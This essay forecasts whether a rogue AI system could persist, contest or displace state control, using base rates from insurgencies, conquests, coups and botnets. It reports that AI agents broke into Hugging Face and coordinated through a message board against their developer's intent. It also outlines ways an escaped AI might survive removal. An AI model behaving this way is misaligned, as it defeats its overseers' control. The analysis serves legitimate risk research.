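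Estimates from individuals are even more selected, because news media report the striking ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given 10 to 20 per cent, but he also said anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

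AI models are a poor substitute for a representative panel. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and almost all of their answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, including the debate about these numbers, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be.

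### Why discussion has not settled the matter

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12 per cent, and that neither side moved far towards the other.

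Participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Even a clear finding would leave most of the disagreement about whether AI could contest state control unresolved, because the sceptics could accept that a system might escape and still believe that people would contain it.

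Lack of knowledge explains some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. But the two groups in the tournament were still far apart after months of reading each other's arguments. They began with different ideas of what normally happens when a new technology appears, so they disagreed about reference classes as much as about AI.

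Agreement among experts would also remove only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts typically expected "substantial" harm but disagreed most about the extremes. They were sharply divided on catastrophic harm, especially for risks without historical base rates, such as misaligned AI.

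The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. According to Axios, it judged that the systems of the time could not cause it. The report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that judgement is based on older systems than those forecasters must consider now.

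## How often do insurgencies survive or win?

The worried and sceptical forecasters disagreed partly about which past cases to compare with rogue AI. Insurgencies are the usual choice because they are well-documented cases of states trying, and sometimes failing, to suppress an opponent. AI systems may not resemble human rebels, and even for humans, the success rate depends heavily on when the count begins and how success is defined.

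RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examines 89 insurgencies that began between 1934 and 2004. Governments won 28 of them and insurgents won 26. Another 19 had mixed outcomes, in which neither side got everything it wanted, and 16 were ongoing when the researchers collected their data in 2006.

### One tally, several rates

The same 26 victories give three different success rates:

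| Insurgencies counted | Insurgent victories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 26 | 29% |
| The 73 that had ended | 26 | 36% |
| The 54 that one side won outright | 26 | 48% |

The first row counts ongoing wars as ones the insurgents haven't won, and the last row excludes compromises. If insurgents eventually won all 16 ongoing wars, their share of the 89 would rise to 47 per cent. One of those wars ended in 2009, when Sri Lanka defeated the Tamil Tigers, and another in 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul.

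RAND's researchers counted an insurgency as won if it overthrew the government, took independent territory or achieved a dramatic political success. They called the outcome mixed if the government survived but made concessions. They recorded the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya as a government victory because Britain suppressed it in the 1950s, although Kenya became independent in 1963. Someone interested in who ended up ruling Kenya might code it as an insurgent victory.

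The study included only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people in total, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 on each side. The researchers started from an existing list of 127 conflicts, dropped 51 that mostly looked more like coups or insurrections, and added others.

Other studies use different criteria for inclusion. RAND's later *Paths to Victory* (2013) covers 71 insurgencies since the Second World War and includes only those that had ended, so it has no "ongoing" category. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program and Peace Research Institute Oslo (UCDP/PRIO) dataset has a much lower threshold of 25 recorded battle deaths in a calendar year, so it includes many short conflicts. About 64 per cent of the African internal conflicts it had recorded by the early 2010s lasted five years or less. In RAND's data, only about a third of the finished insurgencies ended within six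 years. The regions differ as well as the thresholds, but a forecaster who takes "typical length" from one source and "chance of victory" from the other would be combining two different populations.

The full tally probably overstates the chance that a new insurgency will defeat an established state outright. It includes nine wars for independence or majority rule that had an outright winner, and insurgents won eight of them. Most of these wars started before 1980, and RAND attributes the victories largely to the spirit of the time, when colonial rule was losing its legitimacy. Insurgents won 18 of the other 45 wars with an outright winner, or 40 per cent. Compromise has also become more common. About one in eight of the finished insurgencies that began before 1976 had a mixed outcome, compared with about four in ten of those that began later.

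### Surviving, holding ground and winning

An insurgency can survive without controlling anything, control a region for years without winning, or win. These three outcomes correspond roughly to persistence, contest and displacement, and they occur at very different rates.

RAND puts the median length of an insurgency at ten years. Its full data also show what happened to the ones that lasted longer. These are the 73 that had ended:

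| Years after the start | Still fighting | Insurgents later won | Government later won | Mixed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 26 (36%) | 28 (38%) | 19 (26%) |
| 2 | 62 | 22 (35%) | 25 (40%) | 15 (24%) |
| 10 | 37 | 13 (35%) | 17 (46%) | 7 (19%) |
| 20 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 7 (58%) | 2 (17%) |

Insurgents who had lasted ten years were no more likely to win than those who had just started, so the table doesn't support the popular idea that insurgents win simply by not losing. The lower share in the last row could be chance, because only 12 cases were left after 20 years. The table understates how long insurgencies can survive because it omits the 16 ongoing ones, five of which had already lasted at least 20 years.

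It is often unclear when an insurgency has ended. RAND found that losing governments tend to collapse quickly, while defeated insurgencies fade slowly. An insurgency that starts to fail around its tenth year typically dies out around its sixteenth. Some return after being defeated, as the Shining Path did ten years after its 1992 defeat in Peru.

Insurgents held territory far more often than they won. In 74 of the 89 cases, they held some before the war ended, usually a region and occasionally only city neighbourhoods. RAND inferred this from their ability to keep government forces out or hinder their entry, which is close to the definition of contest. Holding territory didn't predict victory, though. Among wars with an outright winner, insurgents who had held territory won 22 and lost 23, while those who had never held any won four and lost five. Five in six is probably too high an estimate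 of how many new groups will reach contest, since a group that never holds any ground is unlikely to be involved in a war that kills 1,000 people.

A forecast that an insurgency will deny a government control of territory for years can prove right even if the insurgency eventually loses, as the Tamil Tigers did in Sri Lanka. The Tigers formed in the 1970s and began fighting in earnest around 1983. In 2002 the government let them rule a semi-autonomous zone in the north. They continued their attacks, and by 2009 a reorganised army had destroyed their military wing.

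A group that controls very little can also win quickly. In the summer of 1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against a Cuban army of 30,000 to 40,000. The United States had already withdrawn support from the government, and after a few well-publicised defeats, soldiers deserted or changed sides in large numbers. The government had collapsed by the end of the year. The number of fighters was a poor guide to the outcome, which depended on whether the army would keep fighting.

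### Which insurgents win

RAND's researchers compared winners and losers on dozens of characteristics. The strongest patterns concern outside help and the type of country. The shares below are of wars that one side won outright:

| Condition | Insurgents won | Government won | Insurgents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state backed the insurgents throughout | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| A foreign state backed them, then stopped | 2 | 8 | 20% |
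| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Another country willingly sheltered them | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 19% |
| Central command | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| Loose network | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Less than 40% of the population urban | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| At least 40% urban | 7 | 20 | 26% |
| Weak or weakening government | 17 | 7 | 71% |
| Medium or strong government | 9 | 21 | 30% |

RAND reports in its summary that insurgents with state sponsorship won about two conflicts for every one they lost, but only one for every four they lost once a sponsor had wholly withdrawn. The two-to-one figure combines the first two rows of the table, so it understates the contrast between lasting and interrupted support. The row on groups without support is less certain because RAND writes at one point that they won three times out of 18, which conflicts with the table, but the rate is low either way.

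The contrast does not prove that losing a sponsor causes defeat, because sponsors may abandon groups that are already losing. Greece is one of RAND's clearest examples. Yugoslavia closed its border to the Greek communist insurgents in July 1949, and the war was over by the end of the year. But the insurgents had also switched to conventional battles they were badly equipped to fight, and the Greek army had improved under a new commander, so researchers can't say how much the closed border contributed to the defeat.

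Sanctuary overlaps with sponsorship. Insurgents whose hosts couldn't expel them won three wars and lost three, a worse record than insurgents with willing hosts had. RAND suspects that a willing host is partly a sign of broader support, such as weapons and money. A forecaster who raised an estimate once for sponsorship and again for sanctuary could therefore count the same help twice.

Networked insurgencies rarely won, but 14 of the 24 had a mixed outcome or were still going on, compared with 19 of the 57 insurgencies with a central command. This fits Metz's view that loose networks are hard to eradicate but struggle to gather enough power to rule. RAND could not tell whether networks fight badly or whether weak groups become networks because they can't impose a hierarchy.

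In cities, insurgents can gather crowds and hide among strangers, but police can recruit informers and quickly surround a safe house. Uruguay's Tupamaros operated mainly in Montevideo, where half the country lived. They briefly posed a serious threat to the government, then collapsed quickly once the security services infiltrated them. Urban countries also tend to be richer, so terrain may explain only part of the difference.

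RAND found that democratic governments won all nine of their decided wars, while autocracies won 19 and lost 14. Anocracies, which have some democratic institutions but do not function as democracies, won one and lost seven. RAND argues that they gain little from half-hearted reform and avoid the harshest repression to keep up appearances. Government strength is less consistently related to outcomes than the table suggests. Strong governments lost nine of 19 decided wars and medium-strength ones lost none of 11, which RAND thinks may be a statistical accident.

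The insurgents' own military skill made surprisingly little difference. Those RAND rated as highly competent won four decided wars and lost six, while the least competent won four and lost four. With samples this small, RAND suggests ignoring differences of less than about 20 percentage points. The differences for sponsorship and sanctuary are well above that threshold, and the difference for central command is just above it.

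### The groups that never enter the records

All these figures describe insurgencies that became large enough for researchers to notice. In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis set out to trace every rebel group that formed in Uganda after 1986, including those that failed almost at once. She interviewed former rebels throughout the country, officials who had fought them, and civilians who had lived nearby. She could do this partly because a Ugandan amnesty law lets former rebels speak freely.

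Lewis found 16 groups, four of which became viable threats to the government: the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF). The other 12 never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the army destroyed them or drove them across a border.

*Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (Larson and Lewis 2014), a related study of Uganda, defines when this early phase starts and ends. A group exists once it has a command structure and plans for a first attack on the state. It is viable once it has kept a base with at least 100 troops on the country's territory for at least three months. This is a much lower threshold than denying a government control of a region for years.

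Lewis attributes the early failures mainly to information reaching the state. A new group has few members and weapons, so even a weak state can destroy it after learning who and where its members are. Nearby villagers usually find out about the group, and a few informers are enough to expose it. Whether villagers inform depends on what they hear from people they trust about the rebels' strength and cause. Lewis argues that in ethnically mixed areas, favourable rumours spread less well between families, so more people inform and the group usually collapses. Money, heavy weapons and foreign sponsors tend to come later, if the group survives long enough to attract them.

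Standard datasets miss most of these failures. Only seven of the 16 Ugandan groups appear in UCDP/PRIO, and only one, the LRA, appears in the Correlates of War, another widely used dataset. Across central and eastern Africa, Lewis identified 83 armed groups between 1997 and 2015, of which just 32 per cent appear in UCDP/PRIO, according to Gjerløw's review of her book. Lewis also checked 189 statistical studies in ten leading journals on how civil conflicts start or recur, and found that 78 per cent relied on one of four datasets that leave out the earliest stages of conflict.

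This is selection bias, because the missing groups are mostly quick failures. The dataset therefore makes a typical new group look more successful and longer-lived than it is. In Uganda, three groups died within months for every viable one. If the same ratio held for the finished insurgencies in RAND's study, counting the missing groups would cut the median lifespan from ten years to a few months. Late start dates partly offset this bias by making recorded conflicts look shorter. The Correlates of War, for example, dates the start of the LRA conflict to 1993, five years after the group formed.

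Even Lewis's count omits would-be founders who never start a group. She argues that states with good information about their villages face few rebellions partly because these people expect to be caught. A country may therefore have few new rebel groups because deterrence works, and those that do form there may be unusually determined or well hidden.

### From founding to victory

The chance that a newly founded group will win is the chance that it becomes viable multiplied by the chance that a viable group wins:

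P(victory | founding) = P(viable | founding) × P(victory | viable)

Four of Lewis's 16 groups, or one quarter, became viable. If one third of viable groups went on to win, a figure chosen purely for illustration, one twelfth of all new groups would win, or about 8 per cent. Of 100 new groups, 25 would become viable and about eight would win. A researcher whose dataset held only the 25 viable groups would report a success rate of one third, four times as high.

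The starting point can change the answer by a factor of ten:

| When the count starts | Chance of victory | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A group has leaders and plans an attack | 8% | One quarter × one third |
| The group has become viable | 33% | Assumed for illustration |
| The conflict meets RAND's criteria and has ended | 36% | 26 of 73 |
| One side has won outright | 48% | 26 of 54 |
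| One side has won outright, and a foreign state backed the insurgents throughout | 86% | 19 of 22 |

The last three rows depend on facts that nobody knows when a group is founded. A forecaster can use them only once a war is well under way, and even then has to guess whether it will end in a compromise or whether a sponsor will stay.

One third is probably too high for Lewis's viable groups, because a base with 100 troops is a much lower threshold than a war with 1,000 deaths. As a rough check, RAND's list includes two Ugandan insurgencies, the LRA's and the ADF's, so two of the 16 groups, or one in eight, reached RAND's threshold. Multiplying one eighth by RAND's 36 per cent gives about 4.5 per cent.

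The first term is also uncertain. Four successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 52 per cent, even if the groups' fates were independent. Multiplying that range by the assumed one third gives a chance of victory between about 2 and 17 per cent. The Ugandan rate may also not apply to other countries, since Lewis limits her argument mainly to rural areas of weak states. RAND judged that 37 of the 89 insurgencies it studied began large or at least somewhat organised, often under former officials or fighters from an earlier war. Such groups could skip much of the stage at which most of Uganda's rebels failed.

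In Uganda, none of the 16 groups took power. If each had an independent one-in-twelve chance, the probability that all 16 would fail is about 25 per cent, so the record doesn't rule out the 8 per cent estimate. The period also begins just after Yoweri Museveni seized power in 1986 at the head of a rebel army. A count that began a few years earlier would have included his success.

A low success rate per group can still mean a high risk for a state. If sixteen groups each had an independent one-in-twelve chance of winning, at least one would win about 75 per cent of the time. A forecast for a particular country therefore needs to estimate both how many groups will form there and how likely each is to win.

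Counting countries avoids that step. Lewis cites an estimate that one third of countries have experienced internal armed conflict since the 1950s. If all countries had faced the same constant risk for 60 years, that would be about 0.7 per cent a year, or between 6 and 7 per cent over a decade. This is the rate at which fighting breaks out, and only some of those conflicts led to a loss of territory or a rebel victory. The real risk also varies widely between countries, because conflicts are concentrated in poor countries with weak states.

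### Applying an average to a single case

RAND warns against using its findings to predict individual wars. A median duration of ten years does not mean that a particular insurgency will last ten years. In its summary, RAND calls this kind of inference an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group holds for each member. RAND also stresses that the findings are correlations, so removing one factor, such as a sanctuary, won't necessarily reverse the course of a war.

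The underlying codings are partly subjective. Analysts judged each insurgency's popularity, competence and structure from their knowledge of the case, and some judgements were soon out of date. In 2006 RAND rated the Taliban as marginally competent. The study says this rating was certainly no longer true by the time of publication and might already have been wrong in 2006.

The Taliban's case also shows how combining averages can mislead. RAND listed the odds in their favour: about 2 to 1 for having willing hosts in Pakistan, 14 to 8 for avoiding indiscriminate terrorism, 6 to 1 for facing an anocracy and more than 2 to 1 for operating in a poor, rural country. RAND did not combine these odds because it had no way to weight them. Multiplying them gives 42 to 1, or a 98 per cent chance of victory, but that treats each factor as independent evidence. Much of the evidence overlaps, because poor,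 rural countries are more likely to have weak governments, and weak governments are less able to close their borders. The Taliban won in 2021, but that single outcome can't show whether the right estimate in 2010 was 98 per cent or 60 per cent.

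## What do other historical comparisons suggest?

Small foreign armies, slave soldiers and officers planning coups have all taken power from much larger states, and computer worms have outlasted years of efforts to remove them. Each shares something with rogue AI that most insurgencies lack. Only some have published rates, which range from about 50 per cent down to a few in 100,000.

### Small conquering forces

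People who doubt that AI could take over sometimes argue that it would need more power than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo, in an older blog post for AI Impacts, offers three conquests from the early sixteenth century that point the other way:

| Conqueror | His own force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
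| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor at their first meeting, though Spanish control was not complete until 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | States around the Indian Ocean | Held strategic ports by 1513 |

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons were better, but not by enough to explain the results. He credits their strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. By analogy, an AI system that planned and persuaded somewhat better than its opponents might defeat them without inventing new weapons.

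The small numbers in the table are misleading, because all three men relied on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The war was largely an uprising against the Aztecs that foreigners led and later exploited. Kokotajlo accepts this and infers that a conflict might set people with AI advisers against other people, and that the advisers might end up ruling. On that reading, the conquests are mainly evidence about how much a newcomer can achieve by recruiting one side in an existing quarrel.

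Critics attribute the American conquests mainly to smallpox. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle to succeed them became a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor and fled the capital, and that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. The effect of disease on the military odds is also disputed. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, so even if disease had killed nine in ten of its soldiers, he would have been outnumbered 100 to one. But an army that loses nine in ten soldiers also loses most of its commanders, so its strength may fall by far more than 90 per cent. In response to the critics, Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three histories. The caveat seems sensible,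 since two of his three cases involved an epidemic.

The three cases are also all successes. Kokotajlo answers that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be luck, and that he predicted a third case before he had heard of Afonso. That is a fair reply to the charge of luck, but estimating a success rate also requires knowing how many conquests were attempted. A full list would have to include places that Europeans failed to conquer for centuries, such as most of Africa. It would also include Japan, which knew from Dutch traders that an American naval expedition was coming in the 1850s and kept its independence. The three conquests do show that a forecaster can't rule out a state's defeat just because it is much larger than its attacker.

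The Spanish also lost the advantage of surprise over time. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although he could not retake the capital. If rogue AI is similar, a government's first encounter with it would be the most dangerous, and crisis exercises would be valuable even though they don't produce probabilities.

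Of the three, Afonso's campaign is the closest to contesting state control. He tried only to take ports that the empires he fought needed for trade, not to replace the empires themselves.

### Armed servants who seized the state

The Mamluks of Egypt fit a worry more specific to AI, that a state will train powerful servants and then lose control of them. Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers since the ninth century because they considered tribal allies unreliable. They bought boys from outside the Islamic world and trained them for ten to fifteen years. The graduates converted to Islam and received their freedom and grants of land. Two rules kept them from founding dynasties. A Mamluk's sons could not become Mamluks, and his land returned to the state when he died.

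Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who feared his own relatives, bought about a thousand boys and made them into an elite regiment. He died in 1249 while a French crusade was invading Egypt. His widow and the Mamluk commanders hid his death and ran the state, and the army captured the French king. The sultan's heir threatened to purge the senior commanders, and they killed him in May 1250. The Mamluks held Egypt for 267 years, at first through figureheads, and controlled the purchase and training of their own successors.

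The safeguards had limited what any one Mamluk could accumulate, but the commanders acted as a group when they were about to lose their positions. OpenAI's tests in 2026 had a similar gap. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents set up a message board.

However, the sultan had already given the Mamluks weapons, training and command of the army, while an escaped AI system would start with none of these. The case is therefore better evidence about AI systems that a government has put in charge of drones or ministries, which could turn on it without first spending a long period in hiding. The case also doesn't provide a base rate, because slave soldiers had served Muslim rulers for about four centuries by 1250, and a proper count would include every dynasty they did not overthrow.

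### Coups

Political scientists have compiled lists of coup attempts that include the failures. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They count 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded.

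The success rate of coup attempts depends on which plots become attempts. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, so they act only when they have some assurance of success. It counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), and about half of the attempts succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also lists conspiracies that never became attempts, which Powell and Thyne leave out because governments often invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression.

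| What the count includes | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts from 2003 to 2010 (Powell and Thyne) | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Attempts from 1945 to early 2026 (Cline Center) | 472 of 880 | 54% |
| Attempts from 1950 to 2010 (Powell and Thyne) | 227 of 457 | 50% |
| Attempts and conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026 (Cline Center) | 472 of 1,161 | 41% |
| All country-years since 1950 | About 245 of 12,000 | 2% |

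The rates near the bottom of the table are the better starting point for forecasting whether a particular government will fall to a coup next year. The 50 per cent rate is useful only once a coup attempt is under way. The counts are still changing. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to their data.

A rogue AI system that could judge its own chances might also wait until they were good. In that case, years without an attempt would be weaker evidence that the risk is low. METR found that agents in early 2026 had poor strategic judgement, so for now a rogue system might instead misjudge its chances, act too early and fail.

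Coup plotters differ from a rogue AI system mainly in being insiders. Powell and Thyne exclude rebels, foreign armies and mercenaries, so their definition would also exclude an escaped AI system. Even for humans, holding office is often not enough. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win over the army. A rogue system would need soldiers and officials to obey it or stand aside, and it would have no rank or shared career to appeal to. The seven-day threshold is also much shorter than the ninety days that a forecast of contest might require. A coup rate is therefore mostly relevant to forecasts of displacement, and only for systems that already have a place in the chain of command.

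### Self-spreading software

The closest comparisons for persistence are computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, and botnets, networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely. As with escaped AI, the copies run on other people's hardware, and removing them requires the cooperation of many owners.

The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and infected as many as 15 million machines, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Near its first anniversary, at least seven million internet addresses were still infected, each representing one or more computers (*Conficker's First Birthday Looms*). By then defenders had built a sinkhole, which diverts infected machines' requests for instructions to a server the attackers don't control. Six years later, the attackers had abandoned the worm, but van Eeten and other researchers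 at Delft University of Technology still found nearly a million infected machines. If that count is roughly comparable to the one near the first anniversary, infections halved about every two years. The worm was still spreading in 2017, when the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections over the year.

Active operators ran Emotet, a botnet that began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of at least 700 of its servers (Paganini 2021, *Operation Reacharound*). Police arrested two people, and in April a German-led operation removed the program from infected computers (NetSec.news). *Emotet Returns* (Duncan 2021) reports new infections on 15 November. The operators had set up new control servers and were using another criminal group's botnet, TrickBot, to rebuild Emotet (The Record 2021, *Emotet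 botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*).

Conficker survived because its copies were scattered among owners who did not clean their machines, and because it needed no operator. Emotet was almost completely inactive for ten months, then came back because police had not caught everyone who knew how to rebuild it. An escaped AI system might survive in both ways if its remaining copies could do the rebuilding themselves.

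Neither Conficker nor Emotet contested a state's control. Conficker cost European governments and businesses millions through disruption, but no government lost the use of a public function for months to an opponent that kept taking it back. Malware therefore suggests that a program that escapes may be fairly likely to persist, but that programs that persist may still rarely contest a state's control. These two cases cannot provide a precise rate for either outcome, because they are famous partly for having lasted, while many other programs died out unnoticed.

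AI also differs from malware in ways that could make it easier to contain in some respects and harder in others. A worm can run on an old office computer without slowing it down, whereas a large AI model needs expensive processors whose owner is likely to notice if they are taken over. But a capable AI system could look for a way around the block if defenders cut it off from its makers, which Conficker could not do.

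### Freitas-Groff's collection

In 2023 one researcher tried to bring many such comparisons together. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, asked what past cases imply about superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. He assembled several groups of cases and took up to two measurements from each. One was how often the cases led to extinction or a serious failure. The other was what share of the available resources a newcomer took over, or how often an invention transformed society. He then adjusted the figures to a period such as fifty years and averaged them, with weights based on his own judgement of how informative each case was. These are his fifty-year averages:

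| Reference class | Extinction or serious failure | Control of resources, or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| New species with superior abilities | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | 2.3% | Not estimated |

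He gives the first row the most weight because arguments about AI so often appeal to what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven caused no extinctions. The rate therefore depends on which species count as intelligent. It falls to 6.25 per cent when averaged over all eight great apes, and to 0.11 per cent when averaged over about 450 species of primate.

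Unlike asteroids and most inventions, the newcomer in the species comparison pursues its own ends. But mammoths did not design humans and could not study, regulate or switch them off, which weakens the comparison. Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking the comparison's rates are too low for AI, since a superhuman system might improve itself, but he acknowledges that human control over the design could mean they are too high.

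His estimates of the chance that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. His central estimates are between 0.03 per cent (a geometric mean) and 4 per cent (an arithmetic mean of the same material), so the choice of averaging rule alone changes the estimate more than a hundredfold.

His range for AGI's control over current human resources is 5 to 60 per cent, with central estimates of 16 to 26 per cent. These figures are less reliable. For AI's share of the economy after fifty years, he reports an average of 30.5 per cent and a minimum of 34.3 per cent, but a weighted average can't be below its lowest input. He calls the whole study rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

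Neither range is the probability of a contest with a state. Extinction could happen without any contest. The resource figure is mostly a share rather than a probability, and it includes AI that does what people want. If a finance ministry hands its tax collection to an obedient AI system, the share rises without any contest. But a rogue system that kept a country's ports closed for four months would be contesting state control even if it commanded a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Freitas-Groff also starts from superhuman AI, while a weaker system might be able to paralyse a poorly defended state.

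### Assigning a rate when nothing has happened

Nobody has seen an invention cause human extinction or a rogue AI system contest a state's control. The observed frequency of both is zero, but a forecast of zero would mean they are impossible. For inventions, Freitas-Groff avoids this problem by starting with a prior, an assumption about the rate made before counting any cases, and then updating it.

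His prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). A Beta distribution assigns a weight to every possible rate between 0 and 100 per cent, and this one puts the most weight near the two ends. After *s* events in *n* trials, the distribution becomes Beta(0.5 + *s*, 0.5 + *n* − *s*), whose mean is:

estimated rate = (*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

The prior thus works like one imaginary trial that half succeeded. With no events in 20 trials, the estimate is 0.5/21, or 2.4 per cent. The 20 trials have pulled the estimate down from 50 per cent, but the whole of the 0.5 above the line comes from the prior. Other priors give very different answers from the same record:

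| Prior | Estimate before any trials | Estimate after 0 events in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 2.4% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.05% |

A forecaster can also use the record to rule out some rates without choosing a prior. If the true rate were 20.6 per cent, the chance of 20 trials without an event would be 1 per cent. Such a record is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 20 per cent, but it can't show whether the rate is 2 per cent or 0.05 per cent.

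The number of trials is also a matter of judgement. Freitas-Groff counted past inventions that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. His results imply that his narrowest count contains about seven inventions and his broadest about 80, which is why his estimates range from 6.3 down to 0.6 per cent.

Treating the three years of widespread AI agent use as three trials gives an estimate of 0.5/4, or 12.5 per cent a year, for a contest over state control somewhere in the world. Treating 190 countries separately gives 570 trials and an estimate of 0.09 per cent a year for each country. The larger number of trials adds little evidence, because they cover the same three uneventful years and one AI release can affect every country at once. A year also counts as a trial only if some AI system could have escaped and contested state control. If none could in 2024, the absence of a contest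 that year is little evidence about the risk in 2027.

A record with no contests for state control is, in one respect, more informative than a record with no human extinctions. However dangerous past inventions were, the record would show no extinctions, because no one would be left to record one. People would normally survive a contest and could record it.

### Choosing between reference classes

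There are so many reference classes that each side of an argument can pick one that suits it. A worried forecaster can cite the half of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived, and a sceptic can reply with the average over all primates, which is about 450 times lower. The forecaster can then bring up Cortés, and the sceptic can point to the many small expeditions that achieved nothing. Critics call this "reference-class tennis" and say it gets the two sides no further than arguing from intuition would.

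Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, also objects to people who try to end a discussion by announcing an "outside view", meaning a forecast based on similar past cases. If someone insists that AI is just another technology and dismisses any argument to the contrary as the special pleading that the outside view is meant to correct, no evidence about AI can change their forecast.

Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that discussion should start with a base rate. He cites psychologists' findings that forecasts based on similar cases tend to be more realistic, and that the best forecasters begin with a base rate and then adjust it. These findings support looking for reference classes, but they come from problems whose outcomes people could later check, and they don't show that using a very distant reference class is better than using none.

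On the problem of reference class tennis, he argues that some classes remain more plausible than others and that the spread of results indicates a reasonable range. The spread is weak guidance here, because it depends on which classes the collector thought of, and a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 would include the estimates of most people who disagree. His better reply is that a collection of classes shows which comparison a conclusion depends on. In his own data, high estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on the effect of humans on other animals, so a person who rejects that comparison needs another reason for a high estimate.

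Forecasters can limit cherry-picking by fixing their rules for selecting cases before they look at the outcomes. Powell and Thyne defined a coup, applied the definition to 1,259 alleged cases from earlier lists and rejected about 810 of them. A similar rule for conquests might be to count every expedition of fewer than 2,000 soldiers that attacked a state between 1500 and 1600, including the obscure ones.

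Forecasters can also choose a separate reference class for each stage. For persistence, they could use the Conficker worm, which is a fairly good model of how hard it is to clean up machines that belong to millions of people, though a poor model of an AI system's goals. For displacement, the more relevant feature of a coup is that its success depends on the army. Forecasters who disagree about displacement could then discuss whether any soldiers or officials would follow a rogue AI system's orders, instead of exchanging examples.

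## Where does the comparison with human rebels fail?

Insurgencies supply the fullest record of states trying to suppress an opponent, but their success rates apply to rogue AI only where the same causes operate. For example, informers destroy young rebel groups because those groups live among villagers who see them. An AI system on a rented server has no such neighbors, although the company that hosts it could notice and report it. Forecasters therefore need to check separately whether each known predictor of rebel success applies to AI.

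The last column of this table compares a rogue AI system with a human group at the same stage:

| Predictor | Human mechanism | AI counterpart | Shift in the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People join, then need weapons and training | A copy starts with its skills intact once it has compute | Persistence up |
| Popular support | Civilians give food, shelter and silence | Owners of computers fail to notice a copy or to remove it | Persistence unclear, displacement down |
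| Sanctuary | A neighbouring country shelters fighters | Servers in an uncooperative country, or inside a developer's own network | Up where such a place exists |
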